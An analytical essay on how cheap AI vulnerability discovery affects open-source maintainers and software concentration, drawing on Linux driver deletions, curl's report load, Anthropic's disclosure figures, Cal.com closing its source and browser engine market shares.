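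A search of a moderately sized codebase cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus, while GLM 5.1 cost about as much as Sonnet. One search won't find everything, but it costs far less than the $125,000 used earlier as an example audit price. However, a smaller model that might have run on an ordinary workstation couldn't complete the work, and Provos used the stronger Opus 4.7 to judge how serious the 18-year-old flaw was. So Sanfilippo is right that the model has to be good enough, though a well-designed harness reduces how good it has to be. The security writer Bruce Schneier also notes that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

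The best models still reach some people earlier than others. Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by 6-7 months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). A small project that waits for the downloadable model gets it on the same day as attackers do.

Small projects don't always have to wait, since Provos found flaws with commercial models that anyone could pay to use. ISRG also names programmes, including Alpha-Omega and Claude for OSS, that can help open-source developers who can't afford an audit. So a lack of money for tokens probably isn't what holds most small projects back.

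The shortage of people is harder to solve. If 100 contributors had split Firefox's 423 April fixes equally, each would have handled about four. Two maintainers splitting 40 flaws would have 20 each, perhaps on top of other jobs. *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* warns that most open-source projects are already close to burnout, and that a flood of security reports would create a lot of work even if every report were correct.

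The number of flaws per maintainer matters more than the size of the team. Two people looking after a small, well-tested library may have little to repair. ISRG says AI models don't find much in a few projects, because their developers chose safe technology, tested thoroughly and kept the scope narrow. A team of the same size that inherited a large, old codebase is in a much worse position. Mozilla's experience is encouraging for challengers with paid staff, but it is weak evidence of how such a team would fare.

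### Do the flaws run out?

The flood of reports will be easier to survive if it is temporary. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that it is, because "the defects are finite". By April, Mozilla hadn't seen AI find any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It expects this to continue, because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they could understand. If Mozilla is right, a project that starts late or works slowly can still eventually catch up with Firefox.

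But developers keep changing their software, and the changes bring new flaws. A simple model of the number of flaws is:

next month's flaws = (1 − f) × this month's flaws + n

If a project finds and fixes a fraction f of its existing flaws each month and introduces n new ones, its total number of flaws settles at n ÷ f. If n is zero, the total falls toward zero as long as the project keeps fixing a share of its flaws.

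If two projects each start with 1,000 flaws and add 20 a month, the one that fixes half its flaws each month has 55 left after six months and eventually settles at 40. The one that fixes a tenth has about 625 after six months and settles at 200. The slower project improves substantially but always has more flaws than the faster one. Cheap AI searches could help it catch up by raising the share it fixes each month, but only if it has the labour to make the repairs.

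Developers who use AI to write more code may also introduce more flaws, and Mozilla warns that codebases could become too complex for people to understand. ISRG notes that even security fixes can create new vulnerabilities. To catch flaws sooner, Mozilla plans to scan each change as developers add it to Firefox.

But better models find flaws that earlier ones missed. OpenAI tested two of its models on the Linux kernel with the same harness. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced working exploits for 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber for 948. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of finding, checking and writing patches for the 948 at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. The kernel is among the most closely studied codebases, yet the stronger model found hundreds of new ways for an ordinary user to gain complete control.

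Firefox hadn't run out of flaws by November either. It isn't clear how old GPT-6 Cyber's 81 discoveries were. If most were already in the code in April, Mozilla's earlier searches missed them, and if most were newer, developers were still adding serious flaws at a considerable rate. The severity of the flaws doesn't suggest that only minor ones were left, since about 65% of those fixed in Firefox 159 were high-severity, almost the same share as in the April batch from Mythos Preview.

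To be reasonably safe, a project only needs to remove the flaws that are worth an attacker's effort to find. But attackers get better models too, so a small project would have to repeat its search with each major new model.

### Removing many flaws at once

A project with too few people can sometimes avoid fixing its flaws one at a time. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Alex Gaynor, who now works for Anthropic, describes helping a team with an old business application of a few hundred thousand lines. Gaynor found that every database query in it was vulnerable to SQL injection. The application inserted users' text directly into its database commands, which were written in the language SQL, so an attacker could type SQL and the database would run it.

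Checking thousands of queries by hand would have taken far too long. Gaynor's solution was a single new function that took the command and the user's text separately, so the database would never treat the text as a command. The team converted every query to use it, many with a simple search and replace. An automatic check then rejected any new code that accessed the database any other way. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and stopped them coming back.

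In the formula above, a fix like this removes existing flaws and permanently lowers n. Gaynor estimates that similar solutions exist for six of the ten main causes of the known exploited vulnerabilities of 2025, including the top three. Gaynor argues that overworked maintainers, who may feel they can't stop for a major redesign, will never get ahead without one. They should divide it into small, useful steps, Gaynor says, and accept slightly slower repairs for a while.

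Firefox shows that this can also work against AI. Researchers had repeatedly escaped its sandbox by tampering with the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Mozilla locked the templates instead of fixing each case. When it later read the logs of its AI searches, it found many failed attempts to escape this way.

Developers can also rewrite a program in a language such as Rust, whose rules prevent many common memory errors. Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older C++ code. ISRG expects AI to make such conversions much easier, especially for projects with thorough tests that would show if the new version behaves differently.

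Formal verification goes further by using mathematics to prove that a program has a particular property. It used to be extremely expensive. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). A computer can check these proofs, so maintainers don't have to trust the model that wrote them.

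This could help small libraries a lot, but each proof covers only the property and conditions it specifies. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. Someone also has to decide which properties matter and update the proof when the code changes.

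Users can also limit the harm from flaws that nobody has fixed. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, recommends rules that machines enforce automatically, such as blocking outgoing connections from servers unless their owner has approved them. In the 2021 attacks on Log4j, a widely used Java library, attackers typically made a compromised server download further malicious code. This rule would have blocked the download. Provos analyzed public reports of security breaches and found that three such rules would have impeded around 65% of the incidents. A company with these protections has less reason to abandon a small supplier whose code is less thoroughly audited.

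### Writing a replacement instead

AI also makes new software cheaper, so a developer can replace a library instead of waiting for its maintainers to improve it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said he increasingly avoids dependencies and prefers to have a language model reproduce the functions he needs when they are simple enough. Schneier goes further in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, imagining a user who asks an AI model to write an application for one task and deletes it afterwards.

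Private replacements could reduce concentration quickly. A library used by 80% of systems contributes 0.8², or 0.64, to H. If a quarter of those systems each switch to a different private replacement, the library's share drops to 60% and its contribution to 0.36. Thousands of replacements with tiny shares add almost nothing to H. This assumes that the replacements also have different flaws, which is uncertain if the same few AI models write the code.

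Schneier thinks private programs help defenders because a flaw usually exposes only one victim, an attacker often won't have a copy to study, and a temporary program may be gone before anyone finds its flaws. Widely shared code lacks these protections, and Dash (2026) points out that attackers can now examine all of it with the same AI models as everyone else.

However, private replacements may contain more flaws. Schneier wrote in April that AI-generated programs were generally full of vulnerabilities, though he expected them to improve. Private replacements also miss out on the shared auditing that Breunig and Willison emphasise, though Provos's prices make that less of a problem. Searching 50 replacements for flaws once, at $30 to $150 each, would cost $1,500 to $7,500, which most companies could afford. But the owner would have to repair every flaw without help from other users, and wouldn't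 learn from attacks on them.

The balance depends on what the library does. A function that formats dates is easy to replace, and its owner can test it thoroughly. Replacing FFmpeg would mean redoing decades of work on video formats, with many chances to introduce memory errors. Secrecy may protect code that runs only on a company's server, but Schneier expects AI to become able to find flaws in commercial products from the version that customers receive. If developers upload their replacements to shared collections, attackers can study those too. Private replacements will therefore probably add the most variety among small, simple components and do little to reduce dependence on the largest libraries.

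### Which libraries do coding assistants choose?

Most developers who use AI still build on existing libraries, and the coding assistant may choose which ones. Models learn from published code, in which popular libraries appear most often. When an assistant recommends those libraries, developers publish more code that uses them, and later models may then recommend them even more often.

Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models for this preference in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*. Across a range of programming tasks, the models overused well-established libraries such as NumPy, which handles numerical calculations in Python. For some models, nearly half of the uses of such libraries were unnecessary. The models also favoured Python itself. When asked to start projects that needed high performance, for which Python isn't the best choice,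 they still used it 58% of the time and never chose Rust.

These models are now old, and the study measured their choices rather than changes in what developers use. Newer assistants can search for current alternatives, and developers can tell them which library to use, or to use none. But many developers will accept the default. A small project could match a popular library's security and still struggle to gain users if assistants rarely suggest it.

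## What has happened to small and ageing codebases since AI reports arrived?

Some maintainers began receiving large numbers of accurate AI-written vulnerability reports around March 2026. If these reports push software toward a monoculture, small and ageing projects should be losing users to larger rivals that can fix flaws faster.

A project that can't keep up can also delete code nobody has time to maintain, shut down, or stop publishing its source so that outsiders can't search it. People can keep running a program after its maintainers leave, and customers of a company that closes its source can usually keep the same product. H, the measure of concentration, rises directly only when users switch to a larger rival.

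### Linux deletes old networking code

On 23 April 2026, Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the Linux kernel's networking code, asked Linus Torvalds to remove several old subsystems and drivers (a driver is code that operates a particular piece of hardware). Torvalds accepted within a day. The kernel lost 138,161 lines, according to Slashdot's *Linux Drops ISDN Subsystem and Other Old Network Drivers* (2026).

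The deleted code supported ISDN, a digital telephone service that some people used for internet access before broadband. It also supported amateur radio networks, parts of an older telecommunications technology called ATM, a protocol called CAIF for certain mobile modems, and 14 kinds of old network card.

Torvalds's *Pull networking deletions from Jakub Kicinski* records Kicinski's reasons in the kernel's history. An automated testing system called syzbot kept finding bugs in the old code, and beginners kept trying to fix them, which made work for the core developers. Kicinski wrote that the code had to get a dedicated owner or be deleted if developers were to have a chance of "surviving the LLM-pocalypse". Developers had discussed deleting it several times, but somebody always wanted to keep it, and Kicinski could never tell how many of those people used it. Most amateur radio users had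 already switched to programs that run outside the kernel.

AI reports sped up the removal of old code that some developers had wanted gone for years. Whether each piece of code survived depended on whether anyone would maintain it. The kernel kept its support for NFC, the short-range wireless technology behind contactless payments, because one person offered to help.

Andrew Lunn wrote the patches that removed 12 of the drivers, having earlier proposed cutting more than 27,000 lines. TechSpot reports that Lunn used a separate patch for each driver so that anyone willing to maintain one could easily restore it. Lunn saw little point in fixing drivers that might have no users.

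Another developer, Daniel Palmer, objected that users hadn't had enough time to come forward. In *Networking deletions for 7.1*, Kicinski (2026) replied that waiting for more answers on a mailing list has little value, because real users show up a few releases later. Torvalds (2026) said in the same thread that developers could easily restore a driver if it had users, but that he could imagine one of the cards, the 3Com 3c509, only in a museum. Lunn (2026) added that anyone asking to restore a driver should ideally name someone to maintain it.

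In May a developer named Maciej offered to maintain the 3c509 driver, and Kicinski put it back while Linux 7.1 was still in testing. Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Networking for v7.1-rc5* that he had hoped for a smaller kernel but had fond memories of the card and was "not unhappy".

Before the deletion, David Woodhouse saved the driver for Solos, a card for ADSL broadband lines. Woodhouse pointed out that without the driver OpenWrt, a version of Linux for routers, would have to drop some devices, but admitted to not caring enough to find an ADSL line for testing. Kicinski (2026), in *net*, reluctantly kept the driver and warned that it would be removed if a single "fix" for it arrived.

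People who still need deleted code can ask for its return, add it to their own copy of the kernel, or stay on an older version. The last option is only temporary for a machine connected to the internet, because developers eventually stop releasing security fixes for older versions. More deletions are likely. Phoronix reported that Linux 7.2 would drop support for old hardware for ARCnet, an early office network.

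The deletions also brought only slight relief. In May, Kicinski (2026) wrote in *Networking for v7.1-rc5* that the "craziness" continued "with no end in sight", although few if any of the AI-prompted fixes had broken anything for a real user. Some of the extra work came from the developers' own tools. Sashiko, an AI system that reviews new patches, also reported old bugs in the surrounding code. Its developer, Roman Gushchin, planned to move those reports into a separate database, according to an exchange in Kicinski (2026), *Networking deletions for 7.1*.

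None of this makes operating systems more concentrated, because the people affected can keep using Linux. Owners of very old hardware might switch systems, but there seem to be few of them, and most of the obvious alternatives have fewer users than Linux. Everyone else has slightly less code in which an attacker could find a flaw.

### curl runs out of time rather than money

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026), in products from phones to cars. It is already the dominant codebase for its job, so it can't show whether small projects lose users to large ones. But a small group of maintainers does most of the work, which makes it a good test of how such a group copes.

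curl used to pay rewards, called bug bounties, for valid vulnerability reports. During 2025 people sent it large numbers of worthless reports written with AI, and at the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying. It also moved its reports from HackerOne, a website for handling them, to the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, soon called that move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

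The reports that followed were much better, as *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes. Ending the payments probably discouraged some people from sending junk, but AI models were also improving quickly at the time, so it is hard to say how much the policy change helped.

Good reports were harder to manage because the maintainers couldn't dismiss them. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, according to *The pressure*, quoted in Willison (2026). Stenberg was working more than ever, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

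In July the curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the maintainers felt better within days and returned to features and documentation they had neglected. Several other open-source projects also took a break.

On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which the company's OSS Scanner service had found. When curl uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could in principle run its own code on the user's machine, though this would have been very difficult and a crash was more likely. The maintainers cut two weeks from their release schedule and shipped the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious flaws.

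That took 29 days, so curl would have just met Anthropic's coming 30-day deadline. But curl has a full-time leader and paying support customers, and a project run by volunteers in their spare time may often need an extension.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public, and keeps only the more serious ones private. More people can then help assess and fix the publicly reported flaws, but attackers also learn of them before a fix is ready. Stenberg acknowledged this drawback in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. He wrote that the key maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage and that the project had to act to survive.

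In early November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers' verdicts were:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no real security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. The problems were more theoretical than the ones users report, and some were unlikely to matter in practice. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. He was glad to have the flaws reported, but said curl might reconsider taking part if the scanner kept sending such trivial ones.

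Stenberg now says the worthless reports have practically gone. All of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate but far too long. The maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. Stenberg gives the most praise to the security company Aisle, which has found 35 of curl's published flaws over the past year or so. Its employees also did some of the repair work, writing dozens of changes to the code.

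AI has also produced would-be rivals to curl. Two rewrites in the programming language Rust appeared in the autumn, and the makers of one said it cost $8,600. Cheap replacements like that one might add variety. AI agents took about three weeks to convert 185,000 lines of C into what Stenberg counted as 340,000 lines of Rust. During those weeks curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs that the copy still contains. Stenberg also estimated that Rust would probably have prevented only 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities. He has an obvious stake in the matter, but he is right that a company choosing a library needs to know that somebody will still be repairing it in five years, and a cheap conversion gives no assurance of that.

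### Why do so many reported flaws remain unpatched?

Many other projects have the same problem. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded some of the May figures, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the number confirmed. The latest figures from Anthropic (2026) are for November.

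| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged a possible flaw | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewers checked it | about 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reviewers confirmed it | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or its partners told the maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers patched it | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number of unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because reports arrived faster than patches.

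These rows don't all track the same group of flaws. Of the 5,087 reports in November, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Some will be false alarms. Many confirmed flaws have not yet been reported.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no recorded patch more than five months later. The true figure is uncertain, because unannounced fixes are easy to miss. Anthropic also found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

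Outsiders have questioned the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. About five months into the programme, Garrity (2026) noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's headline total included 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information.

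Garrity also found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The backlog is therefore probably less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest. curl's experience suggests the same. Reviewers working with Anthropic confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, close to the 91% of curl's 45 findings that identified a real problem. But Anthropic's count of confirmed flaws includes ones that maintainers may never fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code.

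Even a minor flaw takes time to assess. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Some now get hundreds at once. If each report takes two to eight hours, 100 of them would take one person 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work. Many people who send reports can't answer questions about them, because an AI model did the analysis. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

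Companies with paid staff seem to manage better. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Security, a tool for checking one's own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its launch. The company attributes the speed mostly to users repairing code they owned. This is weak evidence that well-staffed owners repair flaws faster, which is one part of the argument for concentration, because the total covers an unknown number of companies and doesn't show how hard the flaws were to fix.

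A patch also doesn't help until it reaches the user. Stenberg describes a large American power-infrastructure company that asked curl's developers to update an old copy of their library on a Windows machine. They couldn't, because another application had installed it and only that application's maker could safely replace it. The company was still running code with known flaws, even though curl itself is well maintained. Thousands of Windows programs use the library, and many include their own copy.

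### Cal.com closes its source

Cal.com makes software for scheduling appointments. In 2026, after five years as an open-source company, it stopped publishing the code that runs its service. Its co-founder and chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, gave security as the only reason (Pumfleet, *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*). AI can now search published code for flaws systematically, and one of his examples was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. He compared publishing code to handing attackers the blueprints of a vault. FOSS Force reported that he went further on LinkedIn, writing that "open source is dead".

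The company had reason for concern, because in January researchers at Gecko Security had revealed flaws that let an attacker take over any Cal.com account, including administrators' accounts, according to *Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings* (Underhill, 2026).

Closing the source changed less than it sounds, however. It's FOSS points out that Cal.com's production code had already diverged from the public version, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data. Attackers can also keep studying the old public code, and any flaws they find may still be exploitable wherever the two versions overlap. New code should be harder to search for flaws, at least while it stays on Cal.com's own servers. But well-meaning outsiders can't search it either, so the company will have to find more of the flaws itself.

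Customers of the hosted service don't have to do anything. People who want to run the software themselves can use Cal.diy, an open version that Cal.com released for hobbyists and developers. A business that wants the production version will have to use Cal.com's service or find another supplier. Some may choose a larger supplier, but Pumfleet's announcement doesn't include the number of people who run their own copy.

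Other projects have kept their source open but restricted contributions. Seuros lists several in *OpenSourceShit Part 1*, including QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, which refuses contributions that its developers know or suspect were written with AI's help. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated contribution in late 2025, partly over copyright and partly because they couldn't review so much code. These decisions are weak evidence about the effects of AI auditing, because they concern new code rather than reports of flaws, and OCaml's came months before Mythos Preview.

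None of these projects has shut down. If one did, a volunteer or a foundation might take it over, and its users wouldn't need to move. If nobody took it over, many users might stay on the abandoned version for years, which would be bad for their security but would leave H unchanged.

### Have users moved to larger projects?

None of this evidence shows users leaving a small project for a larger one because AI found flaws in the small one. The figures from Linux, curl and Anthropic are counts of lines of code, reports and patches, not of users who switched software.

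To detect a move, researchers would need usage figures from before and after April 2026. Market share would work for products that people choose directly. For libraries, researchers could count downloads or the programs that list each library as a dependency. Downloads can mislead because automated systems fetch the same package again each time a developer rebuilds a program. A library's downloads can also rise while its share falls, if its rivals are growing faster. Even a rise in the share of popular libraries might have nothing to do with security, since coding assistants tend to recommend them anyway.

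Maintainers often can't supply these figures. Most companies that use curl's library never tell the project, and Stenberg says the total could change by billions overnight if a single very popular app adopted or dropped the library. Kicinski had the same difficulty with the old networking code.

It may also be too early to see much change. A company that decided in May to replace a library would have had to choose another, rewrite the code that depended on the old one and test the result. Replacing a larger system takes longer.

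curl's break in July gives a rough idea of how its commercial users react when security work stops. The project promised to go on supporting paying customers during the break, so a worried company had a good reason to become one. Not one did, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may instead have expected someone else to deal with an emergency, as Varian's model of free riding would predict. Some could have switched to another library without telling anyone, but a month is very little time for that, and few alternatives run on as many kinds of machine. Users of a less dominant library, with an obvious larger rival, might have been quicker to leave.

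## What does the history of web browsers show?

Web browsers have a much longer record than AI vulnerability reports, which began arriving in large numbers only a few months ago. They are a good test of whether security changes what people use, because a browser runs code from every website its user visits, and a safer one is usually free and takes minutes to install. Over about 25 years, one browser lost a near-monopoly and another took its place. Poor security contributed to the first browser's decline but had much less to do with the later loss of competing engines.

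### How Internet Explorer lost its near-monopoly

In 2003 nearly everyone browsed the web with Internet Explorer, which came with Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues wrote in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft controlled the browser market about as firmly as the operating system market, where Windows had 94% of American consumer sales. Microsoft had built the browser so deeply into Windows that users couldn't easily remove it. Geer and colleagues saw no technical need for this, since Apple got the same benefits from Safari with a library that was easy to replace. With so little competition, Microsoft let its browser stagnate, releasing version 6 in 2001 and version 7 only in 2006.

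In June 2004, attackers began using a serious flaw in Internet Explorer, which trusted files on the user's own computer far more than web pages. A malicious site could open a frame (a page within a page) and redirect it to one of those trusted files. If the site opened a dialog box just before the redirect, Internet Explorer checked the frame's old address and let the site put its own code into the frame. The code then ran with the same trust as the local file and could do anything the user could do. According to US-CERT's *Important Internet Explorer Update Available* (2004), a web page or an email could use flaws like this to install software that stole financial information.

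The flaw became public on 3 June, but Microsoft had no update that greatly reduced the attacks until about 2 July. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Internet Explorer does not properly validate source of redirected frame* (2004) suggested several protections for users, including switching to a different browser. InternetNews' *US-CERT* overstated this advice as a government warning to stop using Internet Explorer.

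CERT also explained why switching browsers would only partly help. Some websites relied on features that only Internet Explorer had. And the browser's code would remain in Windows, where other programs could still use it, so people who switched would still be exposed to some of the same flaws.

Firefox 1.0 came out five months later, on 9 November 2004. According to Statista's *Chrome Beats Firefox in Battle for No. 2*, it was downloaded 100 million times in its first year, and Internet Explorer had a 90% share when Firefox launched. By November 2008, Firefox had passed 20% and Internet Explorer had fallen to 69.78%, according to Fortune's *Mac Internet share hits record 8.87%* (2008). H, the sum of squared shares, therefore fell from at least 0.81 to about 0.53 in four years.

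It is hard to say how much of this was due to security. Firefox also had tabs, which Internet Explorer lacked until 2006, and most people kept using Internet Explorer through years of bad publicity. But the episode counts against any simple argument that popular software must become safer. Microsoft had more users and more money than any other browser maker, but it had little reason to spend that money on the browser until it had a serious competitor.

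Google launched Chrome in 2008. On desktop computers, it overtook Firefox in 2011 and Internet Explorer in 2012, according to Statista's *Worldwide browser market share by platform*. WPShout notes that Chrome's share in January 2023 was 65%, the same as Internet Explorer's in January 2009.

### Why did Opera and Microsoft give up their engines?

Google builds Chrome from an open-source project called Chromium. Chromium originally used WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari. In April 2013 Google made its own version of WebKit, called Blink, and the two have developed separately since. Firefox uses an engine called Gecko.

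Opera had its own engine, Presto, until 2013. That February it announced that it had 300 million monthly users and would move to WebKit and Chromium. Its technology chief, Håkon Wium Lie, said in the announcement that its experts would do better to help improve WebKit and Chromium than to develop another engine. Wium Lie (2013) also told WebKit's developers, in *Opera and WebKit*, that the switch would free up resources.

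Opera's *300 Million Users and Move to WebKit* gave web developers a second reason for the switch. Many mobile websites had "only been tested in WebKit browsers", so they could malfunction in Opera even if its Presto engine followed published web standards. Opera could either keep adjusting Presto to suit those sites or adopt the engine they already worked with.

Microsoft had replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which used the EdgeHTML engine. In December 2018 it announced that Edge would move to Chromium. Microsoft (2018) wanted "better web compatibility for our customers and less fragmentation of the web" for developers, who would have fewer browsers to test. It also wanted to offer Edge on every supported version of Windows, update it more often and perhaps bring it to Macs.

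Microsoft built two prototypes before moving Edge to Chromium, according to an article carried by Frontend Focus. Blade put Blink inside the existing Edge application, while Septagon used the whole of Chromium. Microsoft chose Septagon after a reorganisation had drawn more attention to Edge's problems. In OnMSFT's *Microsoft’s Joe Belfiore opens up about difficult Edge decisions* (2019), the executive in charge of the change pointed to competition from Google's web-based collaboration tools. Microsoft was improving its own Office tools and wanted a better browser to run them in.

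Neither company gave security as a reason for its switch. Opera mostly wanted to save engineering effort, and Microsoft mostly wanted websites to work in its browser. Microsoft also cared about distribution. Its plan for more frequent updates would have helped security, but it presented the updates as a way to give everyone the same web features. Finding and fixing security flaws probably added to the work of maintaining an engine, but the public statements don't show that this was decisive for either company.

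Both companies were under pressure from a different feedback loop than the one in the argument about AI audits. Developers test their sites in the most popular engine, so sites break more often in the others. Users then leave those engines, which gives developers even less reason to test in them. A small engine can lose users this way even if it is secure.

This still happens. In August 2026, the makers of Ladybird, a new browser with its own engine, found that nytimes.com and cnn.com sent it broken pages. Ladybird (2026) reports that both sites displayed properly once the browser stopped sending them its name.

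### How many engines are behind the brands?

Expanded Ramblings' *Internet Browser Statistics, History and Facts 2026* gives worldwide shares for January 2026, from the web-traffic tracker StatCounter. They cover phones, tablets and computers:

| Browser | Share | Usual engine |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 66.29% | Blink |
| Safari | 17.95% | WebKit |
| Edge | 5.33% | Blink |
| Firefox | 2.62% | Gecko |
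| Samsung Internet | 2.28% | Blink |
| Opera | 1.95% | Blink |

Counted by brand, H is:

0.6629² + 0.1795² + 0.0533² + 0.0262² + 0.0228² + 0.0195² = 0.48

The four Blink browsers have 75.85% between them, so counted by engine H is:

0.7585² + 0.1795² + 0.0262² = 0.61

The six brands are about as concentrated as 2.1 equally popular browsers, and their engines are about as concentrated as 1.6 equally popular engines. Smaller browsers account for the remaining 3.6% of use. If they all used Blink, H by engine would be 0.66.

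Another reason the engine figure is slightly too high is that Apple has long required iPhone browsers to use WebKit, so some of Chrome's share belongs to WebKit. If Chrome on iPhones made up 3 of Chrome's 66 percentage points, H would be 0.58.

Newer figures come from the internet company Cloudflare, which counts requests to the websites it serves. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* gives Chrome 68.60% of human web traffic from July to September 2026, and Safari 17.77%. Its *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* gives Firefox 3.65%. Firefox's share was 7.40% on desktop computers and 0.66% on phones, where Chrome made about 105 requests for every one from Firefox.

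Cloudflare and StatCounter count different things, so comparing January's figures with the summer's can't show whether AI has changed which browser people use. Even one tracker's figures can change a lot in a month. StatCounter's share for Chrome rose to 68.98% in February, according to Expanded Ramblings. That rise increased H by brand from 0.48 to 0.51, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a rise of the same size after April would be weak evidence that AI had caused people to switch browsers.

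### What does sharing an engine do for security?

A small browser maker that adopts Chromium gets a lot of security work it could never pay for itself. Google designed Chrome around a sandbox from its first release, and Edge, Opera and Samsung Internet can build on that design. Chrome 153, released on 8 September 2026, fixed 230 vulnerabilities, according to The News International's *Google fixes Chrome security flaw already being used against users* (2026). Other browser makers can adopt the fixes in the shared code without finding the flaws themselves.

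The companies can also share the cost. In January 2025, Microsoft joined a new Linux Foundation initiative to support Chromium's open-source projects (Microsoft, 2025). Varian's model of free riding suggests that smaller users will leave most of the work to whoever has the most at stake, but Google and Microsoft, two of the world's richest companies, now depend on this code.

Browsers built on Chromium also share its flaws. One of the 230 flaws was in V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, so it exposed other Chromium-based browsers as well as Chrome. Attackers had found it before Google did, yet Google had rated it only medium severity, which is another reason not to judge danger from severity scores alone.

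It was at least the seventh Chrome zero-day that attackers had exploited in 2026. Underhill's *Google's Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (2026) had reported the sixth four days earlier, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Patches Exploited Chrome Zero-Day* (2026) described another in November.

Edge needed fixes too. Notices collected by the security company Mondoo and by Canada's national cybersecurity agency, beginning with Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft Edge security advisory (AV26-143)* (2026), give dates for five of the exploited flaws:

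| Flaw | Fix in the main version of Edge | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2441 | 14 February | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| CVE-2026-3910 | 13 March | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| CVE-2026-3909 | 16 March | Mondoo |
| CVE-2026-5281 | 1 April | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| CVE-2026-11645 | 9 June | Mondoo |

A shared fix can reach users at different times. Microsoft also maintains Extended Stable, a version of Edge for organisations that want new features less often. Its users got the February fix on 17 February, three days after everyone else, according to Mondoo's *MS EDGE 2026 02 17* (2026). Attackers were already using the flaw, so the delay left Extended Stable users exposed for three more days.

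The wait is sometimes short. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Update Chrome now*, reported a Chrome fix for an exploited flaw on 9 June, the same day Edge got its fix for CVE-2026-11645. This was probably the same flaw, in which case Edge users waited little or no longer than Chrome users.

Chromium's code is public, so attackers can often see a fix before Google ships it to Chrome users. Google said in 2023 that the average gap had fallen from 35 days to 15 after it began releasing security updates every two weeks, and it then moved to weekly updates. Any delay at Microsoft or Opera adds to this gap. A gap of a few days is more dangerous now that AI can cheaply turn a published fix into an exploit.

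Browser makers also add flaws of their own. Most of the flaws fixed in a June update to Edge came from Chromium, but PiunikaWeb's *Microsoft Edge 149.0.4022.80 update arrives with dozens of security fixes* (2026) highlights one in Microsoft's own features. Edge users therefore depend on both the Chromium team and Microsoft to find flaws.

Chromium is also inside many programs that don't look like browsers. Developers use a toolkit called Electron to build desktop applications from web pages, and each application contains its own copy of Chromium, as How-To Geek's *How Microsoft is about to make Google Chrome even better* explains. Updating Chrome doesn't update those copies, the same problem Windows programs have with curl.

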